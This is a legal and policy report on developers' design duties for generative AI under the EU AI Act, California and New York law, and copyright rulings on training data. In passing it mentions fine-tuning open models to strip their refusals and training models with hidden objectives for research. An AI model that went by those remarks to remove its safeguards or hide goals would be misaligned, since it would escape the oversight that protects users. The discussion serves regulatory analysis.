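# Legal duties of generative AI developers to design for safety, fairness and lawfulness

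## What a duty at the design stage is

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, audio, video or code in response to instructions. The companies that build it determine most of what it will do before anyone outside uses it, by deciding what data it learns from, which requests it should refuse and how much testing is enough. A duty at the design stage is a legal obligation about those choices. Some of these duties bind a company before release, even if nobody is ever harmed. Courts apply others only in a lawsuit, when they ask what the company should have done differently years earlier.

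In this report, a developer is whoever trains a model or commissions its training. In EU law, a "provider" is whoever develops a model or system and puts it on the market under their own name. A deployer is a business or public body that uses an AI system in its own work, such as a bank with a customer-service chatbot.

### From data to product

Developing a large language model, the kind of model behind chatbots, begins with data collection. The developer gathers text from web crawls, books, code repositories and licensed archives, then removes duplicates and junk. A court is most likely to be interested in what else the developer chooses to exclude, such as pirated books or pages full of people's medical details.

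The next stage is pretraining. The model starts as a huge set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, with random values. It repeatedly predicts the next fragment of a text, and the training software adjusts the parameters slightly to make the correct fragment more likely. After enough repetitions, the model can write fluently about almost anything. At this stage the developer decides how large a training run to pay for, and EU law imposes extra duties on developers for the largest runs.

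A freshly pretrained model only continues text and does not reliably answer questions or refuse requests. Fine-tuning trains it to do both. People write good answers or rank the model's own, and further training makes the model more likely to produce answers like those they wrote or preferred. Somebody has to write the instructions these people follow, and a plaintiff's lawyer will want to know who did if the instructions reward agreeable answers even to a user in crisis.

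Then the developer tests the model by measuring its performance and having people try to provoke bad behaviour (adversarial testing, or red-teaming). The decisions of legal interest are which harms to look for and what result would stop the release. The developer also adds safeguards, such as filters that screen prompts and outputs, and chooses how strict to make them. Novelli, Casolari and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI in EU Law*, argue that legal assessments of a developer's care should consider techniques that limit a model's randomness. One is temperature scaling, a sampling setting that controls how much chance enters into the choice of each word.

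The last two stages look more like ordinary product design. At the interface stage, the developer decides, for instance, whether to check users' ages. At release, it decides whether to publish the model's parameters, which lets others remove the safeguards, or to keep the model on its own servers, where the developer can still correct it.

The earlier a decision comes in this sequence, the fewer people can undo it. A business that licenses a finished model can add its own filter, but it can't change the data the model was trained on. This is the basic argument for placing duties on developers.

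### Safety, fairness and lawfulness as legal terms

In ordinary speech all three words are elastic. Their legal meanings are narrower.

Safety means freedom from unreasonable risk of harm. The EU's AI Act defines "risk" as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity, as did the draft that the European Parliament adopted in June 2023. American negligence law has a well-known test for whether a risk is unreasonable, which Judge Learned Hand wrote as an inequality in 1947: a party is careless if B < P × L, where B is the burden of a precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the loss. Suppose a filter costs $50,000 and would remove a one-in-a-hundred chance of a $10 million injury. The expected loss is $100,000, which is more than the filter costs, so leaving it out is careless. Nobody has a good figure for P with a new model, which is a large part of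 why design duties rely so heavily on testing.

Fairness means compliance with discrimination law, which covers both treating people worse because of a protected characteristic and neutral-looking practices that disadvantage a protected group without adequate justification. The June 2023 draft listed "diversity, non-discrimination and fairness" among its general principles. Its demands to include diverse actors and promote cultural diversity were broad and hard to enforce, but a judge can apply its demand to avoid discriminatory impacts and unfair biases that EU or national law already prohibits. Computer scientists also define fairness statistically, but they have too many definitions for a legal duty to rely on the word alone. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) sets out six, together with an impossibility result.

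Lawfulness covers both how a developer makes a model and what the model produces. Either can be unlawful when the other is not. For example, a model trained entirely on licensed text can still produce defamatory text. As Novelli and colleagues point out, outputs are highly unpredictable even to a model's creators, so a developer can't promise that a model will never produce anything illegal. A workable duty for outputs therefore has to concern the precautions a developer takes. Even precautions have drawbacks, since a filter strict enough to catch every libel would also block a good deal of legitimate journalism.

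### Regulation before harm, liability after it

A regulator can enforce a design duty before anyone is hurt. Under the final AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models (models that can do a wide range of tasks and go into many products) must evaluate them and test them adversarially. A developer that fails to do this breaches the Act even if its model has harmed no one, and the European Commission's AI Office can act on that breach.

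Courts examine a design after someone has suffered a loss and sued. In a negligence claim, the court decides whether the developer took the care a reasonable company would have taken. Under strict liability, the claimant need only show that the product was defective and caused the harm, however careful its maker was. A design defect is a flaw in the plan of a product, present in every copy.

A company might build an emergency-room triage assistant on a generative model and never test how it responds to patients who describe chest pain in slang. The AI Act lists emergency triage as a high-risk use, which is subject to stricter rules. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Future of Life Institute's copy of the amendment that entered into force in July 2026, postpones those rules, so they do not apply yet. Once they do, an authority that discovered the missing test could take the product off the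 market even if no patient had been harmed. If the assistant sends home a patient who then dies, the family can sue, and their case will probably centre on the same omission.

The missing test can also shift the burden of proof to the developer. In January 2024 Novelli and colleagues analysed two proposed EU directives, one on strict liability for defective products and one on fault-based liability. Under both, courts would presume a defect or fault if a developer breached the AI Act's high-risk requirements, and the developer would have to rebut that presumption. The EU adopted the product directive later that year, and the Commission withdrew the other in 2025. Both proposals also required defendants to disclose relevant evidence, and refusing would trigger a presumption against them. Test reports that a developer writes for a regulator may therefore become evidence in court.

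Novelli and colleagues think this link between the two systems suits language models poorly. The high-risk rules require a developer to predict effects on health, safety and fundamental rights, but a model not yet adapted to a task has no single purpose on which to base those predictions. The objection is serious when applied to the developer of the underlying model, but much weaker when applied to the maker of the triage assistant, who knew exactly what the product was for.

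### The proposals of 2023

The question of who should carry design duties became urgent when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, while EU legislators were still negotiating the AI Act. The Act sorted AI systems primarily by what people use them for. The Council, which represents national governments, wanted to extend the high-risk rules to general-purpose systems.

In early 2023 three legal scholars, Philipp Hacker, Andreas Engel and Marco Mauer, proposed instead dividing the duties by role along the supply chain. Their summary on Oxford Law Blogs (2023) distinguishes four roles: developers who pretrain a model, deployers who fine-tune it for a particular use, users who generate output with it, and recipients who see that output. Their "deployer" adapts the model, so it is closer to what EU law calls a provider. Under the proposal, for example, a company that advertises a design made with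 an image generator would have to disclose that it used one, while a parent who makes a birthday invitation with the same tool would have no duties.

Hacker (2023), in *Expert Testimony on Generative AI*, a submission to the German parliament, sorted rules for generative AI into three layers. Minimum standards would bind every developer. Full risk management would apply only when a model is put to a high-risk use. He compared models to screws, which have to meet aerospace standards if they are for a spacecraft but not if they are sold in a DIY shop. The third layer would require companies along the AI supply chain to share the information that the others need to comply.

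He opposed model-level risk management because he thought it was unworkable. Under the Council's version, a developer would have to analyse every possible high-risk use of its model, including many that would never happen, and design mitigations for deployments that didn't yet exist. He expected that only the richest companies would manage this, and that small and open-source developers would drop out. His example of work at risk was Stable Diffusion, an image generator that grew out of a university research project in Munich.

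The screw comparison is limited because a buyer can inspect a screw and measure its strength, but a company that buys access to a language model can't see most of what went into it. Some faults, such as a skew in the training data, are also hard to repair downstream. Hacker partly accepted this. His minimum standards for all developers included selected data-governance duties, cybersecurity and content moderation, because he thought some risks were too important to leave to whoever adapts the model. His dispute with Parliament was about which risks those are.

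Parliament's list was much longer. Parliament adopted its draft on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* summary. Article 28b of the draft covered "foundation models", meaning models trained on broad data at scale and adaptable to many tasks. Before releasing one, even a free and open-source one, a developer would have had to show "through appropriate design, testing and analysis" that it had identified the dangers it could reasonably foresee and reduced them, whether they threatened people's health, safety or basic rights, the environment, or democracy and the rule of law. Developers of generative models would also have had to train and design them with "adequate safeguards against the generation of content in breach of Union law".

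Hacker, commenting on the committee version a month earlier, said that Article 28b in effect classed every foundation model as high-risk. A recital in the draft stated otherwise, which was formally correct because Article 28b was a separate and shorter list of requirements. But Hacker had the stronger argument in substance, because the article required risk mitigation and a quality management system whatever the model was for, and those are the most demanding parts of the high-risk regime. He also objected to making private companies assess their effects on fundamental rights, because those rights mostly bind the state.

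### What the final Act dropped

Negotiators reached a political agreement on the Act in December 2023, and Parliament approved it on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, according to the European Parliament. The adopted text replaces the June 2023 amendments (European Parliament, 2024). The final Act has two tiers of duties for developers of general-purpose models. Every developer has the basic duties in Article 53 (Future of Life Institute, *Article 53*), and developers of models with "systemic risk" have additional duties. Systemic risk means the risk of large-scale harm that stems from a model's high-impact capabilities and can spread along the value chain (Future of Life Institute, *Article 55*).

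| Duty in the June 2023 draft, for all foundation models unless noted | What became of it in the final AI Act |
|---|---|
| Identify and mitigate foreseeable risks to health, safety, rights, environment, democracy and the rule of law | Binds only developers of systemic-risk models, and only for systemic risks |
| Examine data sources for suitability and bias | No equivalent for models; high-risk systems have a data-governance duty |
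| Achieve appropriate performance, predictability, interpretability, corrigibility (how readily people can correct the model), safety and cybersecurity | Evaluation and cybersecurity for systemic-risk models; no interpretability or corrigibility duty |
| Build in safeguards against illegal output (generative models) | No general equivalent |
| Run a quality management system and register the model | No equivalent for models |
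| Write technical documentation and inform companies that build on the model | Survives for general-purpose models, with some exemptions |
| Publish a summary of copyright-protected training data (generative models) | Survives, and now covers training content generally |

A developer below the systemic-risk tier is left mostly with duties on documentation, disclosure and copyright compliance. Hacker got the narrower risk management he had asked for, but not the minimum standards on data and cybersecurity that he wanted in place of the broader version. The July 2026 amendment restores the rule on illegal output in one small area by prohibiting AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent.

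The Act also left Parliament's general principles out of its binding articles. Even in Parliament's draft, developers would have owed only "best efforts" to follow them, and the draft said that the principles could be applied without creating new obligations.

### A duty in several pieces

No jurisdiction has one general duty to build generative AI safely, fairly and lawfully. The list of what the AI Act lays down in Article 1, as shown in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), includes prohibited practices, requirements for high-risk systems, transparency rules and rules for general-purpose models, but no general duty of safe design. The US Congress has not passed a statute imposing one either. China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI probably come closest, since they combine rules on training data, discrimination and content, but they apply only to services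 offered to the public.

Anyone who wants to know a developer's duties therefore has to piece them together from several laws. Hacker starts with data protection, discrimination and product liability law, which bound developers in Europe before the AI Act. The AI Act adds two sets of duties, one for models and one for the systems that companies build from them. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) stresses that the two are independent, so a company that trains a model and sells it as a hiring tool has to satisfy both. The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary document that model developers can follow to show compliance, covers only the duties for models.

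In the United States, the same company would face state negligence and product liability law, federal and state employment discrimination law, and any AI laws its home state has passed. These laws were drafted separately, and complying with one can make it harder to comply with another. For example, if the company deletes every record of ethnicity from its training and test data, it reduces its privacy risk but loses the easiest way to find out whether the tool discriminates.

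## Which companies, research teams and modifiers are covered

Negligence, discrimination and data protection law apply to developers of every size. Most rules written specifically for AI models apply only to models above a certain size, which legislators in the EU and the United States measure by the number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) a developer used in training.

### The EU's two thresholds

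Few companies could say for certain whether their model is versatile enough to count as general-purpose under the AI Act, so the Commission added a number. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. That is roughly what it takes to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data. (A common approximation is six operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of text, in the training data. A billion parameters and 17 trillion tokens come to about 10^23.)

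The figure is only indicative. One example in the guidelines is a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that can only transcribe speech, so it is above the threshold but isn't general-purpose. An unusually versatile model below the threshold would count as general-purpose. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine a model developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

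The second threshold, set in the Act itself, is 10^25 FLOP. The Act presumes that a model trained with more computing power than this has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models, and treats it as posing systemic risk. Its developer then takes on the additional duties for such models, and must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. In practice, notification is often due before training has finished, because developers plan their use of computing power in advance. A developer can argue that its model is not among the most advanced, but bears the burden of proof. It can't rely on the safeguards it has added, because the Commission's view is that the underlying risk remains and needs managing.

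The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The developer can ask for a reassessment after six months, but must give new reasons.

### When a modifier becomes a provider

Under the Act, fine-tuning can produce a new model, but the Act does not specify when the fine-tuner takes on a developer's duties. Under the European Commission's rule of thumb, whoever modifies a model becomes a provider if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. A modifier who can't find out or estimate the original figure should use a threshold of a third of 10^25 FLOP for a systemic-risk model and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, modifiers will exceed the threshold only in exceptional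 circumstances.

The one-third compute threshold is only indicative. The underlying test is whether a modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and compute is a poor guide to systemic risk. Fine-tuning a model until it stops refusing dangerous requests takes a tiny fraction of the original compute, yet it may change the risk more than a year of legitimate improvement would. Someone who does this falls below the threshold but could well be a provider under the underlying test, and the Commission would be free to treat them as one.

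A modifier who becomes the new provider of an ordinary model has to document only the changes they made and the training data they used, while one who becomes the new provider of a systemic-risk model takes on all the systemic-risk duties.

### California and New York

The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), usually called SB 53, sets a compute threshold ten times the EU's upper threshold. It defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a foundation model using more than 10^26 operations. According to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, most of the obligations apply only to "large" frontier developers, whose gross revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial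 Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the compute count includes later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, so a developer can cross the threshold by continuing to train an existing model.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, is meant to match California's definitions, including the thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue.

The revenue test protects small companies, but revenue is an odd measure if the concern is what a model can do. A laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and almost no sales would be exempt from most of SB 53, however capable its model was. The affiliates clause does prevent a large company from avoiding the test by moving its training into a subsidiary with no income.

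### Research teams

The EU AI Act has two exclusions for research. Article 2(6) excludes models and systems built specifically for scientific research and used solely for that purpose. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development done before a model or system goes on the market or into service. Article 2(8) applies to commercial laboratories as well as universities. It doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, so a group that tries out an AI tutor on a real class can't rely on it.

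A university group is most likely to lose the scientific exclusion by releasing its model to everyone. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, stresses the exclusion's words "specifically" and "sole", which leave little room for a model with a second purpose. Pistillo also cites a paper by Hacker and colleagues arguing that a public release probably has purposes besides research. The university could instead argue that it hasn't placed the model on the market, since that requires supply "in the course of a commercial activity" and giving weights away for other scientists to study doesn't look very commercial. That argument is probably unsafe to rely on, because free supply can count and the Commission lists uploading a model to a public repository as an example of placing it on the market.

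In a company laboratory, it is hard to tell science from product development. Recital 25 of the EU AI Act treats "product-oriented research" separately from scientific research and excludes it only until the resulting model or system goes on the market or into service. Pistillo borrows a distinction from REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, which separates small experiments under controlled conditions from work aimed at developing a product. On that reading, deliberately training a model to have a hidden objective so that researchers can practise finding it is science, while building a model to help engineers train the company's next commercial model is product development. Pistillo admits that the analogy is shaky, because the particle physics laboratory CERN does science on an enormous scale and much basic AI research ends up in products.

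A company may also lose its exclusion without releasing anything. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it to the public. The European Commission counts a model as placed on the market if a company uses it for internal processes that are essential to providing a product or service to others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. Pistillo goes further and argues that it is generally enough to build a model into an internal system and use that system in the EU. But he calls the question open, and the Act's recitals exempt some purely internal uses. Interoperable Europe's *Guidelines implementing AI Act* reports that stakeholders have asked the Commission for more detail on the research exemptions.

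Publishing a model's weights (its trained parameters) tends to end the research exclusion, but it can bring a narrower exemption for open-source models, unless they are systemic-risk models. Under the exemption, the developer doesn't have to write technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model, and a developer outside the EU doesn't need a representative there. Exempt developers still need a copyright policy and must publish a summary of the model's training content. The European Commission interprets "open-source" strictly. Anyone must be free to obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model without paying, and the weights and the information on the model's architecture and use must be public, so a licence limited to non-commercial research doesn't qualify. A university that chooses such a licence strengthens its claim to be doing scientific research, but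 can't fall back on the open-source exemption if that claim fails.

### A model, a fine-tune and a tutoring app

Suppose a company trains a language model at 3 × 10^25 FLOP and publishes the weights in the EU in autumn 2026. A university fine-tunes it on mathematics lessons, using 10^22 FLOP, and publishes the new weights. A start-up then builds a tutoring app for children on the university's version.

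The company's model is at three times the EU's upper compute threshold, so the company has both the basic duties and the systemic-risk duties, and publishing the weights doesn't reduce them. The same model is below California's threshold of 10^26 operations, so it creates no duties for the company under SB 53, whatever the company's revenue.

The university would become a provider if its fine-tuning used a third of the original compute, which is 10^25 FLOP. It used a thousandth of that, so under the rule of thumb it has no duties as a model provider and doesn't need a research exemption. This would be less certain if the fine-tuning had also removed the model's refusals, even by accident. If the Commission decided that the systemic risk had changed significantly, the university would be the provider of a systemic-risk model, with duties that most mathematics education departments could not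 carry out.

As the provider of an AI system, the start-up must design the app so that children know they are talking to a machine. This rule has applied since August 2026. According to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), the stricter rules for high-risk systems in education start on 2 December 2027. Whether they will cover the app depends on its intended purpose. They probably cover an app that a school uses to grade pupils, but not one that explains fractions at home. The start-up's sales material counts as evidence of that purpose. Under the Commission's draft guidance of May 2026, a provider that advertises a system as broadly useful, without excluding high-risk uses, is treated as intending those uses too.

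Under this arrangement, the company must give the start-up documentation on the original model, but nobody has to document the university's changes to it. The European Commission justifies the one-third rule partly by saying that an original developer can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risk. That implies the developer should foresee the effects of smaller ones. This is plausible for fine-tuning in general, but it is of little help to a start-up that wants to know what was in the university's lesson data.

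If the company first released the model outside the EU and its licence clearly excluded use in the EU, then under the guidelines whoever built the model into a product for the EU market would count as the model's provider instead. A start-up that ignored the exclusion could then be responsible for a systemic-risk model it did not help train.

### Who should carry the duties

In *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, Teichmann (2026) proposes four grounds for deciding who should have a duty: control over the relevant part of the design, ability to foresee the harm, benefit from the product, and ability to prevent the harm. For anything built into the model, these grounds mostly favor assigning the duty to the original developer. If a model sometimes recites personal data from its training set, the developer can retrain it or add a filter, which improves every product built on the corrected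 model. A school that rents access to the model can do very little. Teichmann gives other duties to deployers, since a hospital can more easily notice than a model developer when its doctors trust a diagnostic tool too much.

These grounds can conflict, most obviously over open weights. Teichmann defends lighter duties for open models because the developer has given up control over their use. But the developer chose to give up that control after making all the training decisions, and could foresee that some people would remove the safeguards. Lighter duties on that ground alone would reward a company for releasing a model it cannot recall. The Act avoids this in the most serious cases by denying the exemption to systemic-risk models.

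People who work with open models have an answer to the case for upstream duties. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran et al., 2025), the proceedings of a meeting of more than 45 AI experts and practitioners, argues that safety is at least as much a property of the whole system as of the model. For example, a pharmacist and a distressed teenager might both ask how much paracetamol is dangerous. The model often can't tell them apart, but a tutoring start-up that builds on the model knows that its users are children. A developer required to make the model safe for every possible user would have to make it much less useful to the pharmacist. I think the argument is sound, even though some of the paper's authors work for companies that publish open models, including Meta and Mistral, which would gain from lighter upstream duties.

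But it doesn't justify leaving everything to deployers. François and colleagues themselves call the safety of the base model "crucial". They note that most closed models come with built-in safety filters, while developers who use open models have to find or build their own. They also describe speech-to-text tools that put invented treatments into patients' records. A hospital can have doctors check the transcripts, but it can't train the model to stop inventing things.

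Each duty should fall on whoever can fix the flaw. The original developer should be responsible for faults that recur in every product, and the system's builder for dangers that depend on who is using it. EU law roughly follows this rule, except for modifiers, who come between the two. In July 2025 the Commission published a numerical threshold for deciding which modifiers have duties. Teichmann calls for a threshold as if none existed, but he suggests better criteria, namely whether fine-tuning has significantly altered the model's behaviour or adapted it for a high-risk use. These would cover someone who removed a model's safeguards with a little fine-tuning, but not most small fine-tuning projects.

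### What compute fails to measure

The European Commission concedes that training compute is "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". It is an even worse proxy for danger, which also depends on the training data, the safeguards and who has access.

The clearest weakness of the compute threshold is distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one. Under the Commission's counting rules, the developer counts the compute used to generate private training data, but not the compute used to train the larger model. A distilled model can therefore have much of a frontier model's ability while staying well below 10^25 FLOP. More efficient training methods have a similar effect, because the developer doesn't have to count the compute used in the experiments that led to them.

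The standard for "high-impact capabilities" rises with the most advanced models, but the compute threshold for presuming a model has them stays at 10^25 floating-point operations until the Commission changes it. As the most advanced models improve, more developers of unremarkable models will also have to notify the Commission and argue that their models should not be covered.

Compute still has the advantage that a developer can estimate it before training starts, when the model's abilities can't yet be tested. That makes it a reasonable way to decide whom to look at first, provided that someone can correct the mistakes. The EU can correct them by designating smaller models. California has no close equivalent. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the state's Department of Technology can recommend new definitions, but only the Legislature can adopt them. Until it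 does, a distilled model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations stays outside SB 53, however dangerous it is.

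## Copyright and personal data in training

Copyright and data protection law have no compute threshold, so a developer can break the law through its choice of training data however small its model is. Both matter because a developer has to copy a web page before training a model on it. Copyright gives the page's author some control over that copying, and data protection law gives rights to the people the page describes, whoever wrote it.

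### The EU exception for text and data mining

Copying a protected work requires the rightsholder's permission unless an exception applies. For commercial AI training in the EU, the relevant exception is Article 4 of the 2019 directive on copyright in the digital single market. It lets anyone copy works for text and data mining, which the directive defines as "any automated analytical technique aimed at analysing text and data in digital form" to generate information such as patterns. *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (Kochetkov, 2026) explains that the developer must have lawful access to the work and the rightsholder must not have opted out, in machine-readable form if the work is online. Article 3 has a separate exception for scientific research by research organisations and cultural heritage institutions, and rightsholders can't opt out of it.

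Legislators wrote these exceptions before ChatGPT existed. The Court of Justice of the European Union is now considering whether a rule about finding patterns also covers a machine that writes competing text. The Hungarian news site publisher Like Company sued Google over its chatbot Gemini, and Advocate General Maciej Szpunar advised the judges on 3 November 2026. He thinks the exception generally permits training, according to the Court's press release *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026). His opinion isn't binding, and the judges have only begun deliberating.

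Szpunar's (2026) opinion in *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited* is weaker support for developers than it looks. He found no evidence that Google had trained on Like Company's articles, so he advised the Court to reject the questions about training as hypothetical. He warns that on such questions he will sometimes give "a provisional view only". The Court could therefore decide the case without ruling on whether training is lawful.

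*EuGH-Gutachten* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Szpunar would not let developers take material from obviously illegal sources, such as pirate sites and shadow libraries, or get round technical protection. He accepts robots.txt, a file that lists the parts of a site crawlers should avoid, as a valid opt-out. A sentence in a site's terms of use might also be enough, if current crawlers can reliably interpret it.

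On that view, whether an opt-out is valid depends on the technology of the day. In Germany, the photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, a non-profit that builds image datasets. According to the law firm Revera, a Hamburg court let LAION rely on the research exception in September 2024. An appeal court upheld the result in December 2025. It also found that the opt-out, written in ordinary English in a photo agency's terms, had not been machine-readable in 2021. A language model can easily read that wording now. A developer using an old dataset may therefore have to work out what crawlers could understand when it was compiled.

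A common opt-out signal would remove much of this doubt. Biga (2026) argues in *The Battle for Data*, a policy brief funded by Meta, that opt-outs need standardised, machine-readable formats to work. Cornelißen reports that OpenAI, Google and Microsoft intend to honour a shared robots.txt signal against training. But a site's owner controls its robots.txt file, so a photographer whose picture appears on a newspaper's website can't use that file to opt out.

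### Article 53 and the Code's copyright chapter

Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires each developer of a general-purpose model to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to identify and respect opt-outs. According to a recital, this duty applies wherever the model was trained. Copyright is territorial, so a company that trained its model in Texas may have infringed no European copyright. The Act still aims to put that company in breach if it ignores European opt-outs, although recitals don't bind courts as articles do.

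The copyright chapter of the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) turns the policy duty into five measures.

| Measure | What a signatory commits to | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright policy | Write a single policy, keep it current and put named people or teams in charge of it | The Code only encourages publishing a summary |
| Lawful access | Crawl without circumventing paywalls or other technical protection, and exclude sites that European courts or authorities have found to infringe persistently and commercially | The exclusion doesn't reach a new pirate site until an authority has acted |
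| Opt-outs | Use crawlers that follow robots.txt, and honour other appropriate machine-readable signals | Little help to authors whose work appears on other people's sites |
| Infringing outputs | Add proportionate safeguards against outputs that unlawfully reproduce training content, and prohibit infringing uses in the terms of use | No figure for how much reproduction is too much |
| Complaints | Name a contact point and deal with rightsholders' complaints | No duty to remove a work from a trained model |

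The measures on access and opt-outs apply to crawling. A draft of the Code would also have required signatories to check datasets they obtained from others, but the final version leaves this out. This is a large gap, because developers often start from datasets compiled by others.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the whole Code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it has to show copyright compliance some other way. Meta isn't on the European Commission's list of signatories.

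Article 53 also requires a public summary of the content used for training. In the Commission's July 2025 template, developers are asked to list the main datasets, describe any crawling and name the most heavily used internet domains, generally the top 10% by volume of content. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. According to Cornelißen, Szpunar points to this summary when considering how rightsholders can check that a developer respected their opt-outs.

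Kochetkov is much more critical of the summary. He notes that rightsholders can't inspect a training dataset, so the summary is their only routine source of information, and that its level of detail suits regulators better than authors. He coded 40 laws, rulings and policy documents from 2019 to 2026 and found none that gives authors a general right to acknowledgement when a developer trains on their work. His criticism of the summary seems right. A novelist with a small website probably won't find it among the top domains, and a newspaper that does find its domain there still can't tell whether the developer copied its articles before or after the paper opted out.

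### Fair use in American courts

The United States has no statutory exception for training, so developers rely on fair use, a defence that courts assess case by case. Courts weigh four factors: why and how the developer used the work, what kind of work it is, how much of it the developer took, and how the use affects the work's market. Under the first factor, judges ask in particular whether the use is "transformative", meaning that it does something new with the work instead of replacing it. According to Kochetkov, the US Copyright Office concluded in May 2025 that training doesn't automatically qualify as fair use.

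Three trial-court rulings from 2025 applied the factors as follows.

| Factor | Bartz v. Anthropic (training on books) | Kadrey v. Meta (training on books) | Thomson Reuters v. Ross (legal summaries) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose and character | Favours Anthropic: highly transformative | Favours Meta: highly transformative | Favours Thomson Reuters: commercial and not transformative |
| Nature of the work | Favours the authors | Favours the authors | Favours Ross: little creativity in the summaries |
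| Amount taken | Favours Anthropic | Favours Meta | Favours Ross: its users never saw the summaries |
| Effect on the market | Favours Anthropic | Favours Meta, because the authors lacked evidence | Favours Thomson Reuters: Ross was building a competitor |

Both California judges found that the training in these cases was fair use, but they disagreed about the fourth factor, the effect on the market for the original works. In Bartz, Judge William Alsup saw no more harm in a model learning from books than in schoolchildren learning to write from them. Two days later, in Kadrey, Judge Vince Chhabria rejected the comparison because a model can produce books far faster than a person can. He thought a flood of machine-written books could destroy the market for human ones even if no sentence was copied. He ruled for Meta because the thirteen authors had hardly argued this, but he said that training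 without permission would be unlawful in many circumstances. A plaintiff who argued market harm more thoroughly could win before him.

No appeal court has so far endorsed Chhabria's theory. A serious objection to it is that copyright has never protected novelists from competitors who write original books in the same genre, and such books take none of the novelist's expression. But the statute requires courts to consider the effect on the potential market for the work and does not limit this to harm from copies, and no earlier technology could learn from an author's books and then compete with them on this scale.

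The first appeal ruling on whether AI training can be fair use came on 29 September 2026, when the Third Circuit upheld Thomson Reuters' victory, as Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* reports. Ross Intelligence had used material derived from headnotes, the short summaries of legal points in Thomson Reuters' Westlaw service, to train a rival search tool. According to the Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), the court held that the headnotes are protected by copyright. The group thinks this misapplies the merger doctrine, under which nobody can own a form of words when there are very few ways to express the idea. (There aren't many ways to summarise a one-sentence rule of law.)

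Madigan (2026), writing for the Copyright Alliance, which represents rightsholders, expects the reasoning to hurt chatbot developers too, in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* notes that the judges were careful to say this was not a generative AI case. Ross was also an unusually weak defendant, because it was trying to replace the service it had learned from. A general chatbot competes a little with almost every publisher, so the comparison is loose. The ruling is more worrying for a company that trains a medical reference tool on a rival's medical reference database.

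### Pirated copies and the Bartz settlement

Alsup judged how Anthropic acquired its books separately from its training on them. Anthropic had bought some print books and scanned them, which he considered fair use. It had also downloaded more than seven million pirated copies and kept them in a permanent central library. He ruled that this was not fair use, even though training on books was. Chhabria, by contrast, considered Meta's downloads from shadow libraries together with the training they were for. A developer would be unwise to rely on Chhabria's approach, given how much Alsup's approach cost Anthropic.

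In September 2025, facing a trial over its library of pirated books, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,000 per work before legal fees. The class covered only about 480,000 works because many of the seven million files were duplicates or books that nobody had registered with the Copyright Office in time. Anthropic also agreed to destroy the pirated files. In return, the class gave up claims over past copying and training involving the listed works. The agreement doesn't license future training, release claims over outputs that reproduce the books, or require Anthropic to delete any model.

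American law allows damages of $750 to $150,000 per registered work, with the top of the range for wilful infringement, so the theoretical maximum for 480,000 works was $72 billion. The settlement was much nearer the bottom of the range, so Mills (2026) is wrong to call it "a new ceiling for AI copyright exposure" in *AI Copyright Law Shifts With Rulings and Settlements*. It was still far more than the cost of buying the books, which would have been about $14 million for 480,000 books at $30 each.

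### Whether a model contains a copy

All these disputes concern copies made before or during training. If the finished weights also contain a copy of a work, the developer might copy the work again whenever it installs the model on another server, and so might anyone who downloads the model. A developer that trained lawfully in one country could then infringe copyright in another by supplying the model there.

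In November 2025 two European courts reached opposite results within a week. In London, Getty Images had sued Stability AI over the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped its main claim about training because it couldn't show that the training had taken place in the UK, and argued instead that the model itself was an infringing copy. The High Court rejected that argument because the model's weights did not store Getty's photographs. Getty won only a narrow trade mark claim about its watermarks appearing in generated images. Getty took the copyright issue to the Court of Appeal in November 2026 (Pinsent Masons, *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*).

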